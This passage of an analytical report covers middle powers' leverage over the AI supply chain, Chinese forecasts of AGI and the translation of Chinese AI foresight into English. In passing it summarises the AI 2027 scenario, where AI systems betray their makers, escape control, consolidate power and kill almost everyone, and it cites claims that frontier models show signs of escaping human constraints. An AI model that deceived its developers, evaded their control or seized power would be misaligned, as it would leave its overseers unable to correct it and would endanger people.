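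All of these plans except verification by one trusted country work better with several members, but coalitions tend to split. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) observes that middle powers want to reshape the world order but must first work out how to act together. France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica, and the EU signed only in late June 2026. Members also have different things to lose. If the Netherlands and South Korea imposed an embargo, the Netherlands would risk sales, while South Korea could also endanger an alliance that protects it from a nuclear-armed neighbour.

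Gideon Rachman makes a broader objection in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). He thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. In the terms of the rule above, this would mean *h* is low and falling. If he is right, a coalition that waits until it has built up its own capacity may have less bargaining power than when it started.

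Some proposed forms of leverage may also increase dependence. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacks the idea that Europe can gain influence by linking its industry to American AI developers, and predicts that this would bring "further capture". A country that hosts a data centre can threaten to close it, but if local hospitals and factories rely on the models running there, the closure would hurt the host first. Forethought's proposals are therefore more convincing where the computers serve many foreign customers and the host has an alternative for its own needs.

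A country can also lose leverage if others develop substitutes for what it supplies. The Shenzhen lithography project shows that a determined country will try to replace even the hardest component, although nobody outside the project knows how soon it will succeed. The United States also wants to make more chips at home, which would weaken Taiwan's position. A country could respond by developing a new chokepoint before the old one disappears, but Chatham House calls it an open question which companies will become the ASMLs and TSMCs of the 2030s. Foreign buyers may also acquire a promising company, as Google did in 2014 when it bought Britain's DeepMind for over $500 million. Chatham House now regards that sale as a major strategic loss.

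Using a chokepoint gives the target a strong reason to replace it, so an embargo may work only once. American controls gave China a reason to make its own chips, and the June order gave American allies a reason to look for other models. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the period in which the United States can shape the spread of AI is likely to be short and is probably shrinking. Middle powers would face the same problem if they stopped exporting machines or memory to America.

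In some scenarios, a single embargo would be enough to change the outcome. In AI 2027, an embargo that changed two votes in October 2027 could prevent the race ending, even if it gave the United States a reason to replace its Dutch and Korean suppliers within ten years. But the governments involved would have to recognize the decisive moment. American allies learn about the new models late in the scenario, so they could easily have already used their one threat in a dispute over tariffs.

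## How Chinese writers describe the future of advanced AI

Most of the evidence so far about whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence has come from foreign observers, but Chinese planners, engineers, scholars and army officers have also written about the future of AI. Few of them describe a race that ends when somebody builds superintelligence. They expect a long rivalry with the United States, including an arms race in military AI, and several expect AGI. One group of scientists and companies gives 2049 as the date for superintelligence.

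None of these writers speaks for China as a whole. A State Council plan sets targets for officials, a company's outlook helps sell its products, and a professor's forecast represents only the professor's own view. Chinese writers also have less freedom than Americans to write about their own government failing, so some of the calm in their scenarios may reflect what they can safely publish.

### Targets for using AI

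The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”* (2025), an analysis by the Chinese technology outlet Synced, describes the plan's three steps. By 2027, AI should be widespread in science and technology, industry, consumption, social well-being, government and global cooperation, and the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices should exceed 70%. By 2030, the rate should exceed 90%, and AI should be a major source of economic growth. By 2035, China should enter "a new stage of development for the smart economy and smart society".

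China could meet all these targets without AGI if enough people and companies used fairly modest AI assistants. Synced takes the 90% target to mean that nearly every industry and organisation, and most individuals, will use smart devices or agents. It does not explain how officials would measure this, so officials may have some freedom to decide whether they have met the target.

The plan also supports work that a country seeking AGI would want, including AI chips, very large computing clusters and basic research on how to build models. But its dated targets all concern the use of AI. This fits Xi Jinping's call at a Politburo study session in April 2025 for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The new stage of the US–China AI contest under Trump 2.0"), quote those remarks as part of China's answer to American export controls.

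Synced refers to the United States only indirectly, by contrasting China's "universal and shared" approach to cooperation with a "security restrictions" model. It presents other countries as partners in that cooperation. From the plan, it picks out the dangers of models that nobody can explain, false answers and discrimination by algorithms. These are problems for a government that wants people to trust AI in hospitals and offices, but they are far less serious than the loss of control in AI 2027.

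### AGI with a body

The chipmaker Huawei looks ten years ahead in *智能世界 2035* (华为), or *Intelligent World 2035*. Over two years, its researchers consulted more than 100 experts, academics, customers and partners, held over 200 workshops, and drew on data and methods from bodies such as the United Nations and the World Economic Forum. They describe ten technological trends, and under the first they claim that AI must enter the physical world to become AGI.

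Huawei considers three possible paths for AGI. If scaling up models, data and compute keeps bringing large gains, developers could reach AGI with roughly their current methods. If those gains run out, a new design could replace the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and take AI in an unpredictable direction. If no new design appears, progress could level off for years while companies concentrate on making existing models cheaper and more useful.

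The company does not assign probabilities to these paths, but it expects a new architecture to bring a major breakthrough within ten years. This is partly because it counts roughly one AI revolution per decade since 1995 (statistical learning, then deep learning, then transformers), although three cases are weak evidence of a regular pattern.

Huawei argues that current models compress data into probabilities without understanding why things happen. It proposes combining one part that learns from data, another that reasons with rules and abstract ideas, and a third that sets goals and acts. A machine with a body could then test its beliefs by trying things and observing the results.

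Huawei's forecast is ambitious even though its route to AGI is slower or less certain. It expects society's total computing power to be 100,000 times greater in 2035 than in 2025, which requires it to multiply by about 3.2 every year. In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, which covers only AI chips, the world's stock multiplies by about 2.3 every year until the end of 2027. Huawei sells chips, networks and data storage, so it has a commercial interest in such predictions.

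A second outlook, *Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049*, extends further into the future. Yang Yuliang, a former president of Fudan University in Shanghai, presented it in December 2025 at a scientific forum in Tengchong, in south-western China. CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, called it the country's first comprehensive effort to outline long-term technological prospects. Its contributors included research institutes at Huawei, Tencent and China Mobile, as well as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The newsletter ruima summarises the outlook in *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049* and notes that it is not an official position.

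Its dates for AI are far apart by the standards of AI 2027:

| Year | AI Plus plan | Tengchong outlook | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70% penetration of agents and smart devices | No date given | Committee votes to carry on despite the evidence against Agent-4 |
| 2030 | Over 90% penetration | Early AGI prototypes in core industries | AI kills almost everyone |
| 2035 | Smart economy and society | AI can partly improve itself; work changes greatly | Rings of satellites made from planetary material orbit the sun |
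| 2049 | Beyond the plan | Superintelligence | After the end of the story |

The difference comes from a disagreement about how AI improves. In AI 2027, AI speeds up its own development inside data centres. The Tengchong scientists agree that AGI must be able to improve itself, but argue that this ability cannot emerge in a purely digital environment. They say AI has to sense force and temperature, move through space, and learn from its mistakes in places it cannot fully predict. Their own timeline does not fit this argument well, because it puts the first AGI prototypes five years before AI can even partly improve itself.

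If they are right, a lead of a few months in language models would matter less than it does in AI 2027. Progress would depend on robots, sensors and factories, which take time to build, and a country with a large manufacturing industry would have an advantage. However, writing code and designing training runs are digital work, so AI could speed up AI research without a body. Synced also cites an estimate by METR, an American research group, that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, agents could do many month-long tasks by the end of 2028, well before the Tengchong scientists expect robots to be common in homes.

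Huawei contributed to the Tengchong outlook, so the two documents are not independent evidence. They also share ideas about digital copies of the physical world and an internet of AI agents. But two members of China's national academies also endorse the claim about bodies in forewords to Huawei's outlook. A third foreword, by the European computer scientist and Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis, contrasts Huawei's vision with the big technology companies' faith in ever larger models.

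Neither outlook centres its account of AGI on beating the United States. Huawei expects the speed of AI progress to reshape the world order but names no rival in its discussion of the AGI trend. The Tengchong timeline, as ruima summarises it, includes a date for superintelligence but assigns no country a role and contains almost nothing about who controls it. Ruima was struck by how little hesitation the Tengchong scientists show about superintelligence, gene editing and connecting brains to computers. They worry about dignity, privacy and inequality but do not call for a pause.

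### Rivalry that does not end

Chinese scholars of international relations do discuss who controls AI. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University in Beijing has written a book of forecasts for 2025 to 2035, and *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Jia, 2026) introduces Yan's own summary of one of its main arguments. Yan had previously scored a set of his predictions for the years up to 2023 and found 82.3% of them accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were and how he graded them. Many of the new forecasts would be hard to grade because Yan writes only that something "may" happen.

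Yan expects intense competition between the United States and China in 2035 but little risk of direct war. He argues that as their armed forces become more equal, each country will be more eager to gain an advantage but also more afraid of fighting. He compares this to the Cold War, which he considers less dangerous after the United States and the Soviet Union reached a rough balance. He expects the main contest to move to cyberspace, digital technology and AI.

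He also thinks AGI could act against human will, with consequences perhaps as severe as a nuclear winter. To prevent this, the two countries may agree on rules for AGI and then seek support from all other countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear non-proliferation. This resembles Plan A in AI 2040, where the first agreement is also between two governments. Yan's summary does not give a date for AGI or discuss what happens if one country builds it first, when the balance he expects would be most at risk.

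In Yan's forecast, other countries mostly choose sides. Brazil and Russia move closer to China, France and Germany hedge between the two powers, and Japan, India and Britain stay closer to the United States but become less willing to help contain China. Yan explains some of these choices in detail. He expects Brazil, for example, to turn to Chinese technology because its greatest cybersecurity threat will come from the United States. But these countries do not decide the rules for AGI, so his forecast also centers on two powers.

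The forecast is also more critical of the United States than of China. Yan considers what would happen if Donald Trump tried to stay in office, and argues that American foreign policy could reverse every four years. He treats the continuity of Chinese policy as a strength but does not consider a change of leader in Beijing.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is less confident that rivals can reach a stable balance. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* (蔡) ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?"), she examines the theory that war tends to follow when a rising power frightens an established one. She argues that AI makes the trap worse because it can shift power within a few years and because civilian AI is easy to turn to military use. The two sides also cannot count AI capabilities as they count nuclear warheads, so each may overestimate the other and act before its chance disappears. This is close to what happens in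 AI 2027, where fear of DeepCent leads to disaster in one of the two endings.

But Cai Cuihong does not think the trap is inevitable. American chip designers, Dutch machine makers, East Asian factories and Chinese customers need one another. The two powers also face the same dangers from cyberattacks and from AI that escapes control, and she describes superintelligence as a challenge to humanity's survival. Their researchers still share code, data and test results. She calls this "symbiotic rivalry", in which the two powers keep competing but each would suffer if the other collapsed.

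Her policy advice partly undermines this argument. She wants China to make its own chips and models so that it depends less on others. If it succeeds and the United States also moves production home, one of the ties she expects to prevent conflict will weaken. The shared dangers would remain, but governments can more easily disagree about how serious those are than about the effects of a parts shortage that closes factories.

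### Two roads to AGI

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai makes the most direct Chinese comparison of American and Chinese plans for AGI. It appears in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, applications and governance in China and the United States"; Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of five essays. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published the collection in June 2026, a month after the two countries' presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. CISS has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings since 2019, so its writers are used to addressing Americans and have a reason to stress cooperation.

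Lu says the United States follows a "model-centred road", in which the government sets priorities, funds research and supports infrastructure, while a few large companies try to reach AGI by building better models. He says China follows a "general infrastructure road", in which the government connects computing networks, data and industries, opens up places to use AI, and leaves room for several technical approaches. He notes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly name AGI.

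Lu still writes about how China will reach AGI, which he expects to happen more through applications than through a single bet on frontier models. He sees AGI as a basic capability for the country to build into its economy and government, with no single moment of victory. He thinks the American approach is faster but more likely to stall if its main method fails. The Chinese approach is steadier, in his view, but it is harder to coordinate and doesn't guarantee quick breakthroughs. He also accepts that both countries might fail to reach AGI.

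Unlike the claim that the race is a Western story, Lu's account describes two countries that could both reach AGI. Lu treats their two roads as reasonable responses to uncertainty, but does not say what China should do if the faster American road leads to an AI that can rapidly improve itself, which is the case that matters most in AI 2027. China's progress in factories and city services might not help it catch up then.

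The other essays focus more on accidents and war. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, worries that a government may mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks the two countries could win the race in military AI but become less secure. He cites China's official position that it does not engage in AI arms races, but adds that neither country will in practice accept looking weak. He considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which two states that only want safety frighten each other into arming, because he thinks China and the US both want AI to change the balance in their favour.

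Qi proposes a channel through which Washington and Beijing could check whether a dangerous AI event was real, how far it had spread and whether somebody had disguised it. Each side would quickly send the same basic facts, such as when the event began, which sectors it affected and what had been done to contain it. They would leave blame for later. The proposal is narrow enough for a scenario writer to use. In AI 2027, such a channel might have given Beijing earlier warning about Agent-4, if OpenBrain had told the White House and the White House had been willing to share it.

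Third countries have modest roles in the work of Xiao and colleagues. Sun Chenghao, another CISS researcher, denies that he wants a "G2", a world that two powers run together, but says no effective global rules are possible without both. He suggests that Washington and Beijing extend their 2024 agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. In this future, poorer countries would benefit from shared technology for farming, health and disaster warnings but would not set the terms.

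Lu gives other countries a larger role in his 2025 article with Cai Yue, a doctoral student at Tongji. Lu and Cai describe the EU competing through regulation, Britain through safety testing, India through subsidised compute and cheap multilingual models, and the Gulf states through data centres. They argue that this competition adds to the pressure on America's lead, and that Washington has moved from trying to stay ahead to trying to make its lead permanent. Developing countries face pressure to choose between technical systems for political reasons, even when a mixture would serve them better. On this account, the main harm to most of the world is that the two powers limit its choices, and this happens long before anyone builds superintelligence.

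### Officers and party theorists on losing control

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) treats AGI as far more than a useful tool. *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's official newspaper, published it on 21 January 2025. Rong and Hu both work at China's National Defense University, which trains senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng, who has held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the army's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

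Rong and Hu reject the view that AGI will only make existing weapons more efficient. They argue that it could increase the risk of war rather than end war by preventing miscalculation. If AGI makes attack much easier than defence, striking first may be the best defence. Leaders may also trust its predictions too much and take desperate gambles. Rong and Hu doubt that AGI would be a perfect deterrent, because a government would have to decide whether to let machines fire weapons. Refusing would weaken its threat, but agreeing would entrust human lives to something it might not control.

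They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, on how hard it is to control something more intelligent than oneself, and a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They conclude that China must learn to work with AGI and guard against a surprise attack with it by an adversary they do not name. They describe smaller countries as buyers of cheap, easily copied weapons, whose spread could start another arms race, and as weak states that may have no chance against AGI.

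The article shows that people close to China's senior commanders were thinking about AGI as a danger and a weapon by early 2025, but not that the army had a programme to build it. Much of it consists of questions, and it appeared on a newspaper's discussion page, not as military doctrine. Its English translator, writing on LessWrong, found no visible follow-up. Later military writing concentrated on practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

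Concern about losing control has since appeared closer to the centre of the Communist Party. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

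The *Qiushi* essay is evidence that at least some people in the Chinese system take rapid progress seriously. But a government that fears an intelligence explosion might either seek an agreement with Washington or decide that it cannot let Washington reach one first. In the game about racing, a higher chance of losing control makes racing alone less attractive, so this fear favours restraint as long as Beijing does not expect the United States to race anyway.

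### Stories set outside the two powers

None of these Chinese works follows events month by month as AI 2027 does. The nearest equivalents among them are the dated stages of the Tengchong outlook and the short stories of the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan. Someone in China may have written such a story, since one could easily circulate on social media or a forum without attracting attention abroad.

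Chen wrote ten stories for *AI 2041*, published in 2021 with commentaries by Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor and former head of Google China. The book is now useful mainly as a record of what two well-informed people expected before ChatGPT. Chen set one story in Shanghai and one in San Francisco. Most of the others take place elsewhere, in cities including Mumbai, Lagos, Seoul, Tokyo, Colombo and Brisbane, and on an island off Qatar.

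The stories' settings affect their plots. In the Mumbai story, an insurance company's AI raises a family's premiums as their daughter grows close to a boy from a lower caste, because it has learned from the prejudices around it. In the Colombo story, a teenage gamer remotely steers vehicles in emergencies that self-driving systems cannot handle. Both stories show people living with AI that somebody else built, a subject that AI 2027 hardly covers.

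However, their governments rarely decide anything. Under the coding rule for scenarios, India and Sri Lanka would not count as acting, even though events there drive the stories. The worst catastrophe also comes from an individual, a physicist who uses a quantum computer to steal bitcoin and sends armed drones to kill political and business leaders. Lee did not expect AGI by 2041, because he thought it would need about a dozen breakthroughs as important as deep learning. That expectation looks much less certain now, but the book still shows that a writer can put many countries into an AI future by choosing characters who are not presidents or company heads.

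The table compares the main works.

| Work | Time horizon | United States | Other countries | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus, as Synced describes it | 2027–2035 | Implied contrast | Partners in cooperation | Opaque models, false answers, discrimination |
| Huawei | 2035 | Not named in its trend on AGI | Research partners | Lost privacy, unfair algorithms, changes to jobs |
| Tengchong outlook, as ruima summarises it | 2049 | No role in the AI timeline | No role in the AI timeline | Lost dignity, wider inequality |
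| Yan, in Jia | 2035 | Near-equal rival | Choose sides or hedge | AGI that acts against human will |
| Cai Cuihong | No date | Rival that China also needs | Supply parts; the EU makes rules | Misjudgement, loss of control |
| Xiao and colleagues | No date | Rival on another road | Adopt rules, receive technology | Accidents that look like attacks |
| Lu and Cai | Trump's second term | Tries to make its lead permanent | Compete in niches or face pressure to choose | Accidental military escalation |
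| Rong and Hu | No date | Possibly the unnamed adversary | Buy cheap weapons | Surprise attack, loss of control |
| *AI 2041* | 2041 | One setting of ten | Settings for most stories | Armed drones, deepfakes, unfair algorithms |

### Wuhan and the adoption view

According to the translator of Rong and Hu, most Western experts share Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that Beijing is pursuing AI adoption rather than AGI. The AI Plus targets and Xi's April 2025 speech, which did not mention AGI, support this view. But Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector.

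Researchers at CSET think this view misses work that Chinese institutions have described openly. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in the same high-tech district of Wuhan, a large city in central China. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and the district announced a platform meant to bring AI into local industry and science and to serve as a basis for AGI under Chinese control. In 2022 Peking University and its partners set up another institute there, which has built a "large-scale social simulator".

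The simulator is a virtual society meant to contain millions of AI agents, each with its own needs and values. Its developers feed it data about individuals, groups and public services, and want officials to use it to test policies, track people's movements and spot problems early. They also believe the AI will become more intelligent by interacting with this society. China's main science funding body has supported similar work in its 2025 guide to AGI research. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the project to other cities if it succeeds, and conclude that the United States and China are in a race to AGI.

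There is good evidence that the Chinese state backs research on AGI. Some official documents are ambiguous because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". But the scientists behind the simulator say they want to build a human-like mind with emotions, needs and motives, which clearly goes beyond wider use of chatbots.

The evidence for a race is weaker. Wuhan's AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, about as much as 400 Nvidia H100s if the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. On the same assumption, the 30 exaflops projected for the whole city in 2025 would equal about 30,000 H100s, less than 0.2% of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total. A leader of Alibaba's AI team said in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones.

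Hannas and colleagues could reply that this is why Wuhan matters. Its scientists hope to reach AGI with less data and compute by letting AI learn from a real or simulated environment, so chips would be a poor measure of their progress. But the scientists have not yet shown that the method works. A simulator could help a city manage traffic or watch its residents without bringing AGI closer. Researchers who want public money also have a reason to connect their projects to AGI.

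The Wuhan projects also suggest that adopting AI and building AGI are less separate than people in the debate assume. If AI learns by working in factories, hospitals and city offices, then spreading it through the economy is part of the attempt to build AGI. Lu's infrastructure road, Huawei's first trend and the Tengchong outlook all suggest the same connection. This makes Chinese intentions harder to judge from outside. An American official who saw AI agents in nine out of ten Chinese companies could interpret them as ordinary industrial policy or as a way to train a future AGI, and the Chinese officials who paid for them might have wanted both.

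## How translation shapes which AI foresight English readers see

English-language scenarios may omit a country's view of the future because nobody there has written one, or because English readers never see what people there write. In China's case the second explanation must be at least partly right, since Huawei, the Tengchong scientists and Yan Xuetong have all published long-range forecasts. TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76* (2019) pointed out that Chinese AI experts keep up with American work, while Americans rarely follow work in Chinese. The best measurements also concern what Chinese media do with Western scenarios.

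### Western scenarios in Chinese media

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays: AI 2027, *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Adolescence of Technology*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the last of these in January 2026. It sets out the main risks of powerful AI and names the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat.

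| Essay | Chinese articles | Estimated readership | Articles that mention US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Some of the articles on *Situational Awareness* appeared about a year after the essay, when its author's hedge fund was doing well.

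The fellow classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay, and saw a pattern of "serious, sympathetic engagement" in them. Neutral summaries are good evidence that editors expected readers to be interested, but weaker evidence of sympathy. Users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, were more critical. In a thread on AI 2027, several dismissed the scenario as half science fiction or objected to its portrayal of China.

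Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. The 18% for Amodei's essay represents about four articles, so the exact percentage means little, but the difference from AI 2027 is large. Chinese editors may find it easier to print a story in which China is a competitor than an essay that calls the ruling party a danger.

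Any short summary leaves out most of a long essay, and these percentages have no baseline. If half of the American articles about AI 2027 also omitted China, political caution would explain much less of the Chinese pattern.

### From a softened phrase to a missing paragraph

The mildest changes that the AI Frontiers fellow found were in wording. One summary of Amodei's essay discussed the misuse of AI to seize power but did not connect it with the Chinese government. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The most severe change was in a nearly complete translation by the financial news provider Wall Street News, which left out the paragraph that singles out the CCP and gave readers no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

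AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, removed China from the timeline of AI 2027. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, translates AI Era's article. Its timeline runs from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to Agent-5's consolidation of power in December 2027, but omits DeepCent and the theft of Agent-2. Sina Finance and The Paper, a state media outlet, republished the article. Readers of the article learned that AI might take over, but not that in the original, Americans let this happen in large part because they fear a Chinese rival.

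The post covers nine items, most from the first few days after the scenario appeared. Several give the scenario's length as 76 pages when it has 71, which suggests their writers copied from one another. A video account uploaded 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors and left out the later part, including a section called "Race with China".

Less prominent writers kept more of the scenario. One blogger covered the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers, but called China by the nickname "East Big". The most faithful retelling, which even mentioned Taiwan, presented AI 2027 as science fiction and had 24 views. Google's Gemini 2.5 produced the only full Chinese translation, which had 105 views. (The post gives the same figure for a video, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.) The Zhihu thread had 155,480 views, and its users seemed to be using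 the English original.

Both studies attribute most of the cuts to writers and editors rather than to state orders. The original essays are accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese sources discuss the sensitive parts openly. An official instruction would probably have made the omissions more uniform. The AI Frontiers fellow adds that editors may think their readers prefer technology to geopolitics. But neither study quotes an editor, and the LessWrong post says someone higher up may have given instructions about the article in The Paper.

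The post suggests that low readership may explain why censors left AI 2027 alone. That explanation looks weaker now that coverage of the scenario has probably reached over a million readers and the website is still open. The post also proposes treating censorship as a sign of how Beijing sees AGI. If Chinese leaders came to see AGI as a national security priority, they might block foreign forecasts more consistently, allow less variety in domestic discussion and issue an official line. In May 2026, the AI Frontiers fellow found no coherent state-led narrative. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026, which warned about an intelligence explosion, may be an early part of one.

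Chinese research institutes also translate Western foresight. A centre at Fudan University published a Chinese version of a RAND report on AGI strategy, which Yuan (2026) introduces in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. The editors say they followed the logic of the original while making "necessary editorial refinements". They do not list these refinements, so readers would have to compare the two versions to tell whether the changes matter.

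### Who translates Chinese writing on AI

English readers depend on a few newsletters, university centres and volunteers for translations. The best-known newsletter, ChinAI by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, had reached issue 361 by June 2026. Ding told McKinsey that he usually translated something he "really enjoyed reading that week". For some issues, he previews ten recent articles and lets readers vote on which to translate, giving slightly more weight to paying subscribers' votes.

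ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* included articles about a bug in a DeepSeek model and a Chinese supplier to Nvidia, two reports on data, and a profile of an ice factory. One article explained the AI Plus plan and its goals for 2035, but none was a scenario. Ding chooses from articles published in about the past week, so the list favours technology journalism over books and long outlooks. It gives English readers a good sense of what Chinese people in the industry are reading, which is Ding's aim.

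Government documents receive more attention. Stanford's DigiChina project published a full translation of the State Council's 2017 AI plan 12 days after the plan came out. CSET took two days to translate Xinhua's report on Xi Jinping's April 2025 remarks to the Politburo, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies also translated it. One reason for the interest, quoted in the forum post *Xi Jinping’s readout after an AI “study session”*, is that the remarks were among "precious few utterances" on AI directly from Xi.

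Translations of more technical documents can take much longer to appear. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* on safety standards includes a draft from April 2024 that the centre translated in November 2025, after the Chinese authorities had issued the final version. CSET also translates some industry outlooks and accepts requests from the public, so it could translate a long-range forecast if somebody asked for one.

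This selection suits readers who want to know what the Chinese government will do next. But most foresight is unofficial and commits nobody to anything, so translators have less reason to choose it. The selection also tends to reinforce the two-power framing. A translator who works on Chinese texts because China is America's main rival doesn't have the same reason to translate a Brazilian scenario, or a Chinese one about daily life in Colombo.

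No one appears to have published a count of how much AI foresight has been translated into English, or of how often English-language scenarios cite works in other languages. CSET's translation file numbers rose from 618, for an interview published in January 2025, to 660, for a Communist Party document from that October, which suggests about 40 translations in between, on all subjects. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of Chinese scientists' views on AI safety that had about one translated article for each of ten scientists.

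A researcher could produce a better figure by listing the foresight works published in Chinese in one year and recording whether each had a full English translation, only an English summary, or neither. Searching the footnotes of English-language scenarios would then show which of these works their writers had cited. Without such a count, researchers can show that particular Chinese works have few English readers, but not how many such works there are.

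### Two readings of 通用人工智能

The common Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two can mean "general" or "general-purpose". The term can therefore mean AGI in the usual English sense, or something more modest, such as a model that can write, translate and answer questions without separate training for each task.

Researchers at CSET disagree about which meaning to assume. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably. Chinese writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. Hannas and Chang also point out that Pei Wang, a colleague of the researcher who popularised "AGI", proposed the Chinese term for the same concept.

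CSET's own translators take the opposite view in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an interview with a leading AI scientist at Peking University. They chose "general purpose AI" because, according to their note, Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. That may be a good rule for government documents, but it fits this interview badly. Zhu wants machines that find their own tasks and make decisions based on their own values, and he wants to assess them with a test modelled on infant development. An English reader who saw only "general purpose AI" could easily underestimate his ambition.

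The ambiguity matters most in official plans, which rarely define the term. In March 2026 China issued its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. One clause calls for exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. Paul Triolo and Johanna Costigan both discuss the clause in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), as does the AI safety organisation Concordia AI in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). English readers can also find it in Euclera's translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, and in Sinocism's bilingual version, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, which Anthropic's Claude translated.

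| Writer or translation | What China is to explore |
|---|---|
| Triolo | "artificial general intelligence" |
| Costigan | "general-purpose AI" |
| Concordia AI | "AGI" |
| Euclera | "general AI" |
| Sinocism | "general artificial intelligence" |

Triolo thinks the Chinese state has put AGI into its main planning document. Costigan thinks the word "general" describes the uses of the tool, whereas American definitions emphasise human-like intelligence. She reads the clause as closer to the AI Plus plan's aim of using AI everywhere. She also notes that the government's 2026 work report does not use the term, which suggests a longer-term interest.

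The plan's next sentence promotes "general" large models alongside models for particular industries, and there the same two characters clearly mean "general-purpose". But such models already exist, so officials would hardly need to explore paths towards them. The clause about 通用人工智能 therefore probably refers to something more capable, though perhaps not to AI that can do everything a person can.

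*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* presented the goal as news, based on a translation that used the term "general artificial intelligence". The post's author found the goal concerning, though its brief mention suggested to them that the planners did not really understand what AGI would mean. A commenter replied that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and might be better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The author agreed that this changed things, but later added that a five-year plan usually affects officials' promotions, so the clause could still commit state resources in a way that earlier documents had not.

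Something similar had happened in 2023, when the Politburo called for attention to developing 通用人工智能. The newsletter ChinaTalk presented this as "Xi Talks AGI", while Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* used "general artificial intelligence" and listed three possible translations in a footnote. It also quoted a state-run newspaper's definition of the term that included autonomy and creativity. Those qualities suggest something more capable than a versatile chatbot but less capable than a machine that can replace human researchers.

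These translation choices affect the dispute over whether Beijing is racing. China Brief (2025) concluded that AGI "is now written into China’s operating system for modernization". That conclusion is much stronger if official documents mean AGI in the American sense. Hannas and Chang's evidence makes this reading reasonable for many scientific papers, whose authors often add the English abbreviation. For plans written by committees of officials, a careful English writer would keep the Chinese term beside the translation and explain what else in the document supports the chosen meaning.

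### Spanish readers and English translations

Chinese documents sometimes reach readers of other languages through English. Spain's public innovation agency, for example, hosts an English version of the Chinese State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), and Austria's economic chamber hosts Euclera's English translation of the newer plan. A Spanish official who uses such a copy relies on the English translator's decisions.

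Retranslating a Chinese text from English into another language can erase a distinction that the English translator made deliberately. Some translators write "general artificial intelligence" to avoid the associations of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In Spanish, both phrases become *inteligencia artificial general*, the normal term for AGI, because the adjectives follow the noun. French and Portuguese have the same problem. A Spanish article based on a cautious English translation could therefore state plainly that China plans to build AGI.

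Readers can sometimes avoid relying on an English version. The legal website China Justice Observer lists 20 languages on its page about the 2017 plan, including Arabic, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish and French. The page does not show whether those versions were translated directly from Chinese or through English.

### What machine translation changes
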